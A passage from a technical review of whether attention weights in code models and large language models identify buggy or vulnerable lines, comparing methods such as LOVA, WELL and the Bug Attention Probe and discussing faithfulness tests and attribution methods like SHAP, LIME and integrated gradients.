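| Bugsplorer, trained on lines | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

On the Java projects, DeepLineDP's attention was hardly better than chance, since a reader would have to go through 19% of the lines to find 20% of the defects. Replacing the recurrent networks with a transformer helped a little on two of the three tests, while training on lines helped greatly on all three. Only about 0.3% of the lines in a defective Java file are defective. A network can often judge the file by its general character without finding those lines, so its attention won't necessarily be on them.

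The 0.99 is probably inflated, because later releases of a project repeat much of the code in earlier ones. When Mahbub and Rahman tested Bugsplorer on projects outside its training data, it scored 0.87, still far above any score obtained with attention.

Line labels gave a smaller but clear gain for vulnerabilities. LocVul uses one model to flag functions and a second to generate the lines it predicts are vulnerable. The second model is trained on pairs of functions and their vulnerable lines. If a generated line doesn't exist in the function, LocVul substitutes the most similar one that does. Kalouptsoglou and colleagues compared LocVul with attention on the Big-Vul dataset.

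| Measure | Attention | LocVul |
|---|---|---|
| Functions with a vulnerable line in the top ten | 71.4% | 82.8% |
| Vulnerable lines found in the top ten | 57.7% | 79.0% |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the first vulnerable line | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Median false alarms before it | 2 | 0 |
| Code to read for 20% of all vulnerable lines | 0.61% | 0.57% |

The two methods differ most at the top of the list, where the reader starts. They are nearly equal in the last row, probably because both rely on a function-level detector to decide which functions to open. Kalouptsoglou and colleagues split the data at random, which may make LocVul look better than it would on new code. In the *Beyond the Diff* collection, a random split left 57% of the vulnerable test functions with a near-duplicate in the training data.

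In *X-LocVul*, Le and Huynh (2026) audited a similar system and found that 91% of the statements it wrote didn't exactly match any line in the function. After they replaced each statement with the most similar real line, the first suggestion was correct in 84% of cases. They stress that this repair guarantees only that the line exists, not that it is the vulnerable one. The detector that runs before the statement-writing model was more fragile. On functions from a later period, it still ranked vulnerable code above harmless code to some extent, but at the confidence threshold chosen on older data it flagged none of the vulnerable functions, so none would have reached the second model.

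A model trained on lines also can't show why the function-level detector flagged a function. In LocVul the two are separate networks, so the line model would pick the same lines even if the detector had flagged the function because of its indentation. This independence helps someone who only wants to find the bug, but someone who needs to know whether to trust the flag still has to examine the detector.

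## Does the reading carry over to large language models?

Most of the detectors in the previous sections are small. CodeBERT has 125 million parameters and has to learn each labelling task from examples. Large language models have billions of parameters, generate text, and can answer a question about a bug without further training. Most also process code in one direction only, which changes what their attention weights can show.

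Some tools presented as using a large language model still rely on the older detectors. *Attention Distance* (2025) uses line scores from LineVul to steer a fuzzer, a program that looks for crashes by feeding software unusual inputs. It doesn't use larger models because they cost too much to run on whole codebases.

### A new attention layer on a frozen model

The Bug Attention Probe, the method behind *Where's the Bug?*, doesn't read the language model's own attention. It trains a new attention layer on top of the model:

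1. Run each program through a language model whose parameters stay fixed, and save every token's vector at one chosen layer.
2. Pass these vectors through one new transformer layer with 32 heads. A small network turns the result at the program's last token into a prediction, buggy or clean.
3. Train only the new parts, on programs with a buggy-or-clean label and no information about where the bug is.
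4. For a new program, take the last token's attention to every token, average it over the heads and add it up by line.

For a program of $T$ tokens, the score of line $\ell$ is therefore

$$\text{score}(\ell) = \sum_{i \in \ell} \frac{1}{32} \sum_{h=1}^{32} \alpha^{(h)}_{T,i}.$$

AutoFocus also read the weights of an attention layer it had trained to predict the label, but it trained the rest of the network too.

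The researchers tested the probe with Llama 3.2 11B, an open model from Meta, on eight collections of short programs. Three contain syntax errors, such as a missing bracket. The other five contain real bugs from Java projects (the Defects4J collection), small mistakes in Python and Java, and synthetic security flaws in Java and C. The table shows how often each method's top-ranked line was buggy. The first two columns are averages of the published results for each collection.

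| Method | Syntax errors (3 collections) | Other bugs (5 collections) | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random line | 9.1% | 8.4% | 8.7% |
| Asking GPT-4o | 27.9% | 12.3% | 18.1% |
| Linear probe | 27.1% | 16.1% | 20.2% |
| GridLoc | 34.5% | 21.8% | 26.6% |
| Bug Attention Probe | 54.1% | 23.5% | 35.0% |

The linear probe learns to classify programs from the last token's vector, then scores every token with the same classifier. GridLoc is an earlier attention probe in which a recurrent network sets the weights.

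The Bug Attention Probe's lead over GridLoc comes almost entirely from syntax errors, which a compiler would report anyway. On the other collections it was ahead by less than two points, and GridLoc did better on three of the five. But on 437 bugs from a later release of Defects4J, the new probe found 24.6%, compared with 16.5% for GridLoc and 16.6% for a random choice.

Code length is a more serious limit. The probe did little better than chance on Defects4J code of 60 lines or more, and so did every model that the researchers simply prompted. Readers would most want help with functions of this length. The comparison with GPT-4o is also dated, since that model came out in 2024 and much stronger ones have replaced it. The probe still has the advantage that it needs little compute. Using a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters, it found 28.2% of the original Defects4J bugs, slightly more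 than the 26.9% that a 70-billion-parameter Llama found when prompted.

These results are about finding bugs and don't show how Llama would decide whether a program is buggy. The attention belongs to the probe, so even a perfectly faithful attention map would explain only the probe's prediction. The actual map may not explain even that. By the last token, the language model has processed the whole program, so that token's vector may already hold enough information to tell buggy code from clean code. The linear probe depends on this. Training doesn't force the attention onto the faulty line, and the researchers didn't delete highly scored lines to see whether the prediction changed.

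### Why WELL kept choosing the first line

An older method, *WELL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), does use the model's own attention. It fine-tunes CodeBERT to tell buggy code from clean code, then takes the last layer's attention from the classification token at the start, averages it over the heads, and picks the short stretch of code with the highest total. On three collections of artificial one- or two-token bugs, WELL detected and located 79.7% of the bugs on average, while a random pick would find about 1%. On student programs with real bugs, its top-ranked line was buggy 29% of the time.

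Averaging attention over heads can hide a useful head. For mistakes such as `<` in place of `<=`, WELL located 63.9% of the bugs with all 12 heads and 87.2% with the best single head. But Li and colleagues needed examples with known bug locations to identify that head.

In *Where's the Bug?*, WELL averaged 22.6% with CodeBERT, ahead of GPT-4o. With Llama 3.2 11B it averaged only 6.7%, below chance, because it almost always chose the first line of the program.

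#### What a token can attend to

CodeBERT lets every token attend to every other. Llama and most other language models that generate text use *causal attention*, in which a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The model learns to predict the next token, so it mustn't have access to it. Here are some made-up weights for the two lines `x = 7` and `break`, with a marker for the start of the text in front:

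| Row | Start | `x` | `=` | `7` | `break` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `x` | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `=` | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| `7` | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| `break` | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

WELL uses the first row of the attention matrix in CodeBERT, where that row covers the whole program. In Llama, as in any causal model, the first token can attend only to itself, so the first row would be the same for every program and contain no information about the code.

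Column totals, which LineVul uses, have a different problem. Suppose every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. In a 100-token program, the first token then receives $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{100} \approx 5.19$ in total, while the last receives 0.01. Early lines would score highest even though no token gives them extra weight. The last row avoids both problems because the last token can attend to every token in the program.

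#### Attention sinks

But the last row is biased too, toward the start marker. The 0.8 it gives that marker in the example is realistic. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B falls on the start marker. A token that collects attention like this regardless of its meaning is called an *attention sink*. In the smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, 46% of the heads gave the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average. The share was 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model.

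*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) traces attention sinks to the softmax, because a head's attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the first token is always there. It is also the only token that all the others can attend to, and the attention layers never add information from other tokens to its vector, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out.

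Attention on a sink usually has little effect. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) finds that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, as Kobayashi and colleagues had found for BERT's separators. Barbero and colleagues argue that this is useful because it keeps a deep model from mixing its tokens too much. When they replaced "greatest" with "best" in a prompt to Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, the other tokens' vectors changed much more if the start marker was missing. However, *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, mentions recent work arguing that the sink holds global information about the input, but that information wouldn't identify a particular line of code.

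A sink badly distorts line scores unless the tool leaves it out. Suppose the last token of the bubble sort method gives 0.8 of its attention to the start marker and spreads the other 0.2 evenly over the 100 tokens of code. If the tool counts the marker as part of line 1, that line scores about 0.82, while the inner loop's header, the longest line, scores 0.04. Dropping the marker solves this only if the model has one. Barbero and colleagues trained small models without a fixed start marker and found that the sink formed on whatever token came first. In the sorting method, that token would be `void`, which is part of line 1.

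#### Which of these explains WELL's failure?

Either causal attention or the attention sink could be the cause. If the researchers read the first token's row, as the original method does, causal attention would make the result uninformative. If they switched to the last token's row, the sink would favour line 1. *Where's the Bug?* mentions that Llama's attention is causal but doesn't specify which row was used or test the cause. Removing the first token's weight and ranking the lines again would be a simple check, because the first token's row would then contain only zeros, while the last token's row would still give a ranking.

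The paper instead takes the failure as a sign that training on buggy-or-clean labels isn't enough to locate bugs well. That doesn't follow, since the Bug Attention Probe was trained on the same kind of label. The constant choice of line 1 suggests that the problem was how the researchers read the weights rather than what the model had learned.

It also suggests that the comparison needs a baseline that always chooses the first line. On the original Defects4J bugs, WELL with Llama was right 23.6% of the time, compared with 14.4% for a random line and 24.9% for GPT-4o. If WELL was choosing the first line there too, a rule that ignores the code does about as well as GPT-4o on the best-known of the eight collections.

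### Pointing the model at each line

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) began *If LLMs Would Just Look* with a small experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. They inserted a vulnerability at line 70 of a harmless program and asked the model to find it. The model wrongly named lines 18, 82 and 92, which received more attention than other lines, while line 70 received little. When they added an instruction to pay attention to line 70, attention to it rose and the model identified the vulnerability. When they gave the same instruction with the harmless version of the program, attention rose less and the model didn't report a vulnerability.

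The attention matched the model's answer in this example, but the answer was wrong. A reader using the attention map to find the bug would have looked at the wrong lines, even if the map accurately showed what the model had used. The example also can't show that the extra attention produced the correct answer, because the new instruction gave the model a large hint by telling it where to look.

LOVA, the method that Li and colleagues built from this, asks about every line in turn. It numbers the lines and runs the model once on a plain prompt and once for each line $k$ on a prompt that says to pay attention to that line. From each run it takes the last token's attention, adds it up over the heads and over the tokens of each line, and keeps the layers separate. If $A^{(0)}$ is the resulting table for the plain prompt and $A^{(k)}$ the one for line $k$, LOVA computes

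$$D^{(k)} = A^{(k)} - A^{(0)}$$

and keeps the rows for line $k$ and for the instructions. A recurrent network then reads these differences for all the lines of the program and gives each line a probability of being vulnerable. Subtracting the plain run should also remove much of any attention sink, since a sink would be present in both.

The table compares LOVA with two ways of asking the same Llama model directly. F1 is measured over lines, and "top line" is how often the highest-ranked line was vulnerable.

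| Programs | Measure | LOVA | Direct question | Question with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul functions (C and C++) | F1 | 19.5 | 13.1 | 9.0 |
| | Top line | 24.5% | 20.6% | 23.0% |
| CVEFixes files (C) | F1 | 15.5 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| | Top line | 35.8% | 5.1% | 7.3% |
| SmartFix contracts (Solidity) | F1 | 80.0 | 5.5 | 35.1 |
| | Top line | 81.3% | 25.8% | 38.3% |

LOVA did best on long inputs. On the C files, which average 230 lines compared with 60 for the Big-Vul functions, the model could hardly locate anything when asked directly. On Big-Vul the gain in the top line was small, and with two other models, Mistral 7B and Phi 3.5, it was only half a point over a direct question. In the 2026 journal version, *Attention Is All You Need for LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Localization*, Li, Li and colleagues repeat the headline claim that LOVA improves results by up to 14.6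 times. That figure compares LOVA with a direct question on the Solidity contracts. Compared with step-by-step reasoning on the same contracts, the improvement is 2.3 times.

It's hard to tell how much of this is due to attention. LOVA's recurrent network learned from programs with labelled vulnerable lines, while the models that answered questions did not. Mahbub and Rahman found with Bugsplorer that line labels alone can make a large difference. Li and colleagues tried other ways to mark the lines, shrink the attention tables and classify the lines, but no version used line labels without attention. None used attention without the marking either, so the central idea of measuring a *change* in attention remains untested.

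LOVA also lacks attention's main practical advantage, that obtaining the weights takes almost no computation beyond the prediction itself. For a file of 230 lines, LOVA needs 231 runs of the model. With the same number of runs, one could delete each line in turn and measure the effect on the output directly.

### Does behaviour follow when attention moves?

A cleaner test than rewriting the prompt is to change the attention inside the model and leave the text alone. One adds a number $b_j$ to the raw attention score of each chosen token $j$ before the softmax:

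$$\text{weight}_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij} + b_j)}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(s_{ik} + b_k)}.$$

A positive $b_j$ increases attention to the token, and a negative one reduces it. If attention indicates what a model uses, these changes should alter the model's behaviour accordingly. Two studies from 2026 tested this on English text. There seem to be no comparable tests on code.

Earlier research had suggested that tokens such as articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model hold on to the context of a sentence. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the attention on these tokens by 16% to 24% and checked whether the models lost less of the context over distance. They found no significant change in GPT-2 or in a 1-billion-parameter Llama. A 3-billion-parameter Llama seemed to get worse, though that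 rests on only two runs. In a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, gains at short distances and losses at longer ones roughly cancelled out.

Adding new commas between clauses did help in several of the same models. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens contribute through what their vectors contain, not through how much attention they receive. The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment was coarse. They added the same number in every head and layer, and they confirmed the rise in attention only between tokens five places apart. Some individual heads may still matter a great deal. The result is evidence mainly against scores that average over all heads and layers, as those of DietCode and many other tools do.

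Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, found a case where attention was related to the models' answers. They gave ten open models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, but the models often said no when X was false, apparently because they checked whether X was true instead of answering the question. In nine of the ten models, attention from the last token of the prompt to a false claim was significantly higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. This held after correcting for the length of the claim.

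They then reduced each model's attention to the claim while it was answering. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 73.9% to 82.4%. When the question was whether X is true, its accuracy fell only from 80.7% to 79.6%, so the change hadn't simply made it say yes more often. Qwen 3.5 9B gained about one point, which is within the margin of error, and the other eight models showed smaller, mixed or no effects.

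Attention correlated with errors in nine models, but changing the attention clearly corrected errors in only one. Someone who saw only the correlation would have thought attention equally important in all nine. An attention map of code is even weaker evidence, because it is a single observation with no intervention.

### What access each method needs

Reading a language model's attention requires the model's weights or some other access to its internal computation, which most users don't have. Li and colleagues ran open models on their own 80-gigabyte graphics card, where the software library has an interface for returning attention weights. Their statement that these weights "can be extracted through APIs" seems to refer to that interface rather than to a commercial chat service. Nguyen and Salim also restrict their intervention to open models and leave unanswered how closed ones would respond.

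The software also has to produce the attention tables. Fast implementations of attention compute them in small blocks and discard each block after use, so a user has to switch to a slower version that keeps them. By LOVA's count, 1,000 tokens in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads give at least half a billion weights. That number grows with the square of the length, so 4,000 tokens give at least 8 billion. LOVA needs only the last token's row, but standard software returns the whole table.

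Finally, the usual line scores require a model that computes a table of attention scores. Some newer designs, such as Mamba, replace self-attention with a running summary of the text, so the line scores are undefined. Hybrid designs keep self-attention in only some layers, so the scores cover only part of the computation.

The Bug Attention Probe avoids the last two requirements because it needs only a vector for each token and computes its own attention from these. It would still need access to the model's internals, so it can't run on a closed service that returns only text.

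With a closed model, one can only change the input and observe how the output changes. Ehsani, Manotas and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Do LLMs Read Bug Reports?*, using three models, including the closed Claude Sonnet 4, to repair 319 real bugs in Python and Java. They removed different combinations of sections from each bug report, such as the description or the software versions, and measured how much the repair changed. They then converted the changes into scores that sum to 100 within each report. Successful repairs depended more on the description of the bug, and failed ones more on the version information.

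Ehsani and colleagues call these scores "attention", but each one measures the effect of deleting a section of a report. The name makes it easy to miscite the study as evidence that attention shows what a model relies on, when the researchers measured that reliance without examining attention weights.

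## How can the scores be checked?

Anyone who can read a classifier's attention weights and run it on edited programs can test whether the weights identify the statements it relies on. The usual test is to remove the highest-scored statements and measure how far the classifier's confidence falls, then to keep only those statements and measure how much confidence remains. The hard parts are choosing what to compare the results with and making sure the editing itself doesn't cause the change.

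### Running the test on one classifier

Let $c(p)$ be the classifier's confidence in the label it gave program $p$, and let $S$ be the $k$ statements with the highest scores. Two measures come from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for explanations of text models:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(S) = c(p) - c(p \setminus S)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}(S) = c(p) - c(S)$$

Here $p \setminus S$ is the program without the statements, and $c(S)$ is the confidence when only they remain. Good scores give high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, *low* sufficiency. Both formulas measure confidence in the label the classifier gave, even if it was wrong, so unlike AutoFocus they also test explanations of mistakes. Separating the headers of loops and `if` statements from their bodies helps here too.

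An example in *WheaCha* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021, a different group from the one behind SlimCode) shows why the test needs both measures. A graph network correctly names a Java method `addItem`. It predicts the same name when given only the statement `log("Add item;");`, so that statement has good sufficiency. But deleting it from the full method hardly changes the network's probabilities, so the statement's comprehensiveness is almost zero. The statement that adds the item to a list does well on both measures, because the network predicts `addItem` from it alone and `retQueue` when it is deleted.

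For the bubble sort method, separating the headers gives seven pieces. Suppose the classifier's confidence is 0.90 and we test two pieces at a time:

| Basis for choosing the pair | Confidence without it | Comprehensiveness | Confidence with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Random (average) | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Length | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

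Attention does much better than random choice here, but picking the two longest pieces works almost as well. These results would therefore be weak evidence that the weights reflect anything beyond statement size.

A comparison with uniform attention may add nothing, because equal token weights rank statements by length if they are summed within each statement and give every statement the same score if they are averaged. Shuffling the trained weights, as suggested for AutoFocus, works with either sums or averages. Random sets of statements used for comparison should match the chosen set in number of tokens as well as number of statements.

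*ICE* adds a significance test. It first rescales the confidence that remains, so that 1 means all of it and 0 means no more than for an empty input:

$$\frac{c(S) - c(\varnothing)}{c(p) - c(\varnothing)}.$$

In an example from *ICE*, the classifier gives a film review 0.78, its two most attended words alone 0.72 and an empty text 0.50. The two words therefore retain 79% of the review's gain over the empty text (0.22/0.28). They beat 46 of 50 random pairs, which *ICE* describes as strong faithfulness. But its p-value formula adds one to both the number of random pairs they failed to beat and the total number of pairs, which gives (4 + 1)/(50 + 1), or about 0.10. The result for this one review is therefore not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level.

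A single short program provides only weak evidence. Seven pieces form only 21 pairs, so even if attention chose the best pair, the p-value would be 1/21, or about 0.05. The test therefore needs a few hundred programs. It should also use several values of $k$, because *ICE* found that conclusions can reverse when $k$ changes.

### Programs unlike the training data

The main weakness of these tests is that deleting statements creates programs unlike any in the training data. If deleting `int n = a.length;` lowers the classifier's confidence, the classifier may have relied on that line, or the confidence may have fallen because the remaining code is unlike the training data. The problem is worse for sufficiency tests, because two lines alone resemble a real program even less than a method with two lines missing.

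Comparing the deletion of high-attention statements with random deletions helps, because both produce odd code. But some deletions damage a program more than others. The method still compiles after `a[j + 1] = t;` is deleted, but deleting a loop's header leaves its index undefined. If loop headers happen to get high attention scores, the scores will look more faithful than they are.

Deletion can also do so much damage that the test can't separate good scores from bad ones. *On the Reliability and Explainability of Language Models for Program Generation* (2023) ranks the input tokens of models that write code and then removes some of them. Removing the lowest-ranked tokens typically did less harm than removing random ones, as it should. In one case, however, CodeT5+'s performance fell to 3% without the lowest-ranked tokens and almost to zero without either random or top-ranked ones. The last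 two results are too close to zero to show whether removing top-ranked tokens does more harm than removing random ones.

We can't correct for this by lowering every score by a fixed amount, because the bias can go either way. On short texts, *ICE* usually found that attention looked better when the test deleted words than when it replaced them with words from other texts. On long film reviews, the pattern reversed for most models. With Llama 3.2, attention beat random choices 71% of the time under deletion and 92% under replacement. *ICE* recommends running both versions of the test and trusting the result more when they agree.

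*Beyond Fidelity* (2024) argues that deletion-based measures are unsuitable for vulnerability detectors. After the detectors were retrained, most explanation methods located vulnerable code better, yet their deletion-based scores tended to fall. That doesn't show that the measure is wrong, because a retrained detector is a different model. If it relies on more lines than before, deleting a few of them will matter less. The paper also wrongly treats localisation accuracy as a sign of faithfulness.

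#### Edits that keep the code valid

One remedy is to replace code instead of removing it. Renaming `swapped` to `flag` throughout a program tests whether the classifier relies on the name, without changing what the program does. Changing `a[j] > a[j + 1]` to `a[j] > 0` removes the comparison of neighbouring elements but leaves code that compiles.

No replacement is completely neutral. The new condition might suggest another algorithm, just as the replacement text in *ICE* can introduce its own positive or negative words, so the result depends on both the old code and the new. A sensible precaution is to try several replacements for each statement and see whether the effect persists.

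#### Retraining after removal

Another approach, ROAR, comes from image recognition. It removes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest from every training and test image, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new model was trained on images with missing pixels, their unfamiliarity can no longer explain the fall. But as Wang and colleagues point out, the scores came from the old model. We saw with pruning that a retrained network can often do without code that the original needed.

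*WheaCha* retrains models on the original programs plus fragments like those the test will produce. For one Java collection, it added about 337,000 fragments to 665,000 training programs, and 458 students and 84 professional developers helped confirm that the labels suited the fragments. The smallest piece of code that passed both the sufficiency and the necessity test was the same before and after retraining for 92.5% to 97.3% of programs, depending on the model and dataset. Code found by the search of Rabin and colleagues, which checks only sufficiency, stayed the same for 38% to 46%. Checking both conditions therefore seems to give results that depend much less on how unusual the test inputs are.

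*ICE* describes *F-Fidelity* as a compromise that takes less computation and fine-tunes the existing model on altered inputs before running the deletion test. But fine-tuning changes the model, so someone should check that its predictions on whole programs stay the same.

#### Masking attention inside the model

Another check leaves the text unchanged and reduces the model's attention to part of it. *AtMan* multiplies the raw attention scores on a chosen token by $1 - f$ in every head and layer, with $f$ between 0 and 1, and measures how much the model's loss on the target rises. For the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and" with the target "fries", the loss is 1.72. Suppressing "burgers" raises it to 14.2, far more than suppressing any other word.

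This multiplication is flawed because raw scores can be negative, and shrinking a negative score towards zero increases the attention weight after the softmax. The interventions on language models described earlier avoid this by subtracting a number from the raw score, and a large enough number brings the weight to zero.

Masking leaves every other token in its original position, and it works on code that wouldn't parse after a deletion. But masking a statement completely in every layer is equivalent to deleting its tokens and leaving a gap in the numbering. The other tokens get no information from it, so the classifier still has to label a bubble sort without, say, its comparison. Masking only in the last layer avoids this but tests much less, because earlier layers have already copied information from the statement to other tokens. Partial suppression is probably the best compromise.

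*AtMan* can also suppress several tokens with similar vectors at once. It does this mainly for images, where many patches may show the same object, but it would also suit names that recur in code, such as `swapped`.

#### Cases with a known answer

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, test explanations without relying on deletion as the standard. They give a language model a passage that contradicts what it learned in training, such as one that places a Welsh football club's headquarters in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, so a good explanation should highlight it. Attention and integrated gradients both did poorly in most settings, and every method got worse as the text got longer. When there were two passages, attention tended to favor the earlier one.

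A similar test should work for program classifiers. One could add an unusual variable name to every training program of one class, rename the variable to confirm that the classifier depends on the name, and check how highly attention ranks it. A low rank would be stronger evidence against attention scores than a high rank would be for them. A high rank would show only that attention can pick out a planted clue, and natural clues may be less obvious.

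### Other ways to score the statements

If attention does badly in these tests, several attribution methods could replace it. The simplest is *leave-one-out*, which uses the deletion effect of each statement as its score. It needs no theory about the network, but it can divide the credit badly. Suppose the confidence in "bubble sort" depends on the comparison and the swap like this:

| Pieces present | Confidence |
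|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Comparison only | 0.3 |
| Swap only | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Deleting the comparison lowers the confidence by 0.7, and deleting the swap lowers it by 0.6. These drops add up to 1.3, though the two pieces together raised the confidence by only 0.7. Redundant code causes the opposite error. If either of two statements would be enough on its own, deleting just one doesn't lower the confidence, so both score zero.

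**SHAP** handles both cases by averaging over every order in which the pieces could be added. The score of piece $i$ out of $n$ is its Shapley value, a concept from game theory:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[c(S \cup \{i\}) - c(S)\bigr].$$

The comparison adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so it scores 0.4. The swap adds 0 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so it scores 0.3. The scores now sum to 0.7. If either of two interchangeable statements could raise the confidence from 0.2 to 0.9 on its own, each would score 0.35. This way of sharing credit is a reasonable convention, not a fact about the network. The exact calculation needs $2^n$ versions of a program with $n$ pieces, which is 128 for seven pieces and over a million for twenty, so in practice SHAP estimates the values from a sample.

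**LIME** fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one program. It creates altered copies $z$, where $z_i$ is 1 if piece $i$ is present and 0 if not, and chooses the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Bigl(c(z) - b - \sum_i \beta_i z_i\Bigr)^2.$$

The weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original, and $\beta_i$ is the score of piece $i$. The scores explain the simple model, which may not match the classifier, so the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) stresses measuring how well the two agree near the input. In the table above, with equal weights, LIME gives 0.4 to the comparison and 0.3 to the swap, the same as SHAP. But the simple model's predictions are wrong by 0.15 for all four versions, because a sum of separate effects cannot represent a clue that works only in combination.

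**Integrated gradients**, introduced earlier, give scores that sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the real input and a blank one. The scores depend on the choice of blank input, and Han and colleagues designed a different one for each of their three tasks. The steps between the two inputs are also a problem for code, since a vector halfway between a blank and `for` doesn't represent any token. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (2021) notes that code is harder to interpolate this way than image data. Its method, which looks for edits that change a model's prediction, was adopted after attempts to get useful explanations from integrated gradients failed.

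*Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* gives the general formula correctly, but its formula for token scores omits the final multiplication by the difference between the real and blank inputs. Anyone who implements the token formula as printed will get an average sensitivity, and the scores will not sum to the change in output.

**Relevance propagation** starts with the output for one label and passes it back through the network, layer by layer. In the basic rule, each neuron $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

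$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\, R_j.$$

If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 0.8, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. Attention layers need extra rules because they multiply weights by value vectors, and both depend on the input. AttnLRP, a version for transformers, splits the relevance equally between the two and has a separate rule for the softmax. Unlike an attention map, the resulting scores can differ between labels and can be negative for code that counts against a label. But these rules are design choices, and different rules would give different scores. The basic rule also produces very large scores when contributions nearly cancel. For example, inputs with contributions of 3 and −2.9 receive 30 and −29 times the neuron's relevance, so practical versions add a small constant to the denominator.

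The methods also differ in cost and in the access they need:

| Method | Runs for one program | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | One | Attention weights |
| Leave-one-out | One, plus one per statement | Outputs only |
| LIME and SHAP | Dozens to thousands | Outputs only |
| Integrated gradients | Dozens to hundreds, forwards and backwards | Gradients |
| AttnLRP | One forwards, one backwards | Every layer |

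Running a network backwards nearly doubles the memory it needs, according to *AtMan*. Methods that need only the network's outputs can still be hard to use. In *Towards Human-interpretable Explanation in Code Clone Detection using LLM-based Post Hoc Explainer*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) tried one such method, SHAP, on GraphCodeBERT, a relative of CodeBERT that also takes data flow as input. They gave up because SHAP didn't support that input structure.

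### Attention and its rivals on code

*WheaCha* contains the most direct comparison on code. Wang and colleagues treat the smallest code that passes their two tests as what the model really used. It was usually tiny, averaging 6 to 10 tokens. For one method that sorts an array, it was just the name `swapped`. They then checked how often each method's top-ranked features included *all* of this code:

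| Model | Attention, top 10% | Integrated gradients, top 10% | SHAP, top 10% | Attention, top 90% | Integrated gradients, top 90% | SHAP, top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | 52.5% | 8.2% | 4.4% | 69.2% | 27.9% | 55.2% |
| seq-GNN | 41.4% | 1.7% | 6.1% | 60.1% | 25.5% | 60.6% |
| GGNN | 38.2% | 2.0% | 4.7% | 61.2% | 23.2% | 65.2% |
| CodeBERT | 42.0% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 63.1% | 29.5% | 73.6% |

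The first two models predict method names, GGNN finds wrongly used variables, and CodeBERT here writes descriptions of code. Attention did much better than the other methods on the highest-ranked features, which surprised Wang and colleagues. The result supports using attention scores, but some of the numbers are hard to believe.

A random 90% of a program's tokens would include all eight tokens in a given set about 43% of the time. With integrated gradients, the figure was below 30% for every model, which seems worse than chance. The method may have given important tokens strongly negative scores, or something may have been wrong with the setup.

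Attention's success in the top 10% is also puzzling. Half of the code2vec methods in the checked sample had five statements or fewer, and the median size of the essential code was eight tokens. A tenth of a method can contain eight tokens only if the method has at least 80. This puzzling result may be because the percentages count different things. If the top 10% for code2vec means a tenth of the paths, each of which touches two tokens, attention could cover far more than a tenth of the code. According to the paper, the comparison also uses only the 79,208 programs whose essential code a brute-force search had confirmed, but the breakdown of those programs doesn't include GGNN or CodeBERT. The result is a reason to include attention in future comparisons, though I would not rely on the size of its lead.

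Roy, Roy and Roy (2026) developed an explanation method, CoScoreX, because existing explainers often give unstable or inconsistent results on code. In *How Faithful Are Post-hoc Explanations for Transformer-Based Software Models?*, they compared it with six established explainers on four code transformers, using the standard measures of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. CoScoreX was competitive, especially at finding small sets of tokens that preserve a prediction. They list the reliance on masking among the study's limitations.

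For attention's own results on these two measures, the clearest figures come from text and from questions about images. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) reports these averages:

| Networks | Scores | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General attention models | Random | 0.060 | 0.226 |
| | Attention | 0.248 | 0.105 |
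| | Attention × gradient | 0.359 | 0.018 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.370 | −0.004 |
| Transformers | Random | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| | Attention | 0.136 | 0.150 |
| | Input × gradient | 0.090 | 0.159 |

Attention clearly beat random scores, but in the first group the better gradient methods beat attention by a wide margin. In transformers, attention's advantage over random scores was smaller, though it did better than the simple gradient method. The paper also counts "violations", where a score's sign doesn't match the input's actual effect. For transformers, the violation rate was 0.454 with attention and 0.468 with random scores, so attention was barely better than random scores at showing whether an input supported or opposed the prediction.

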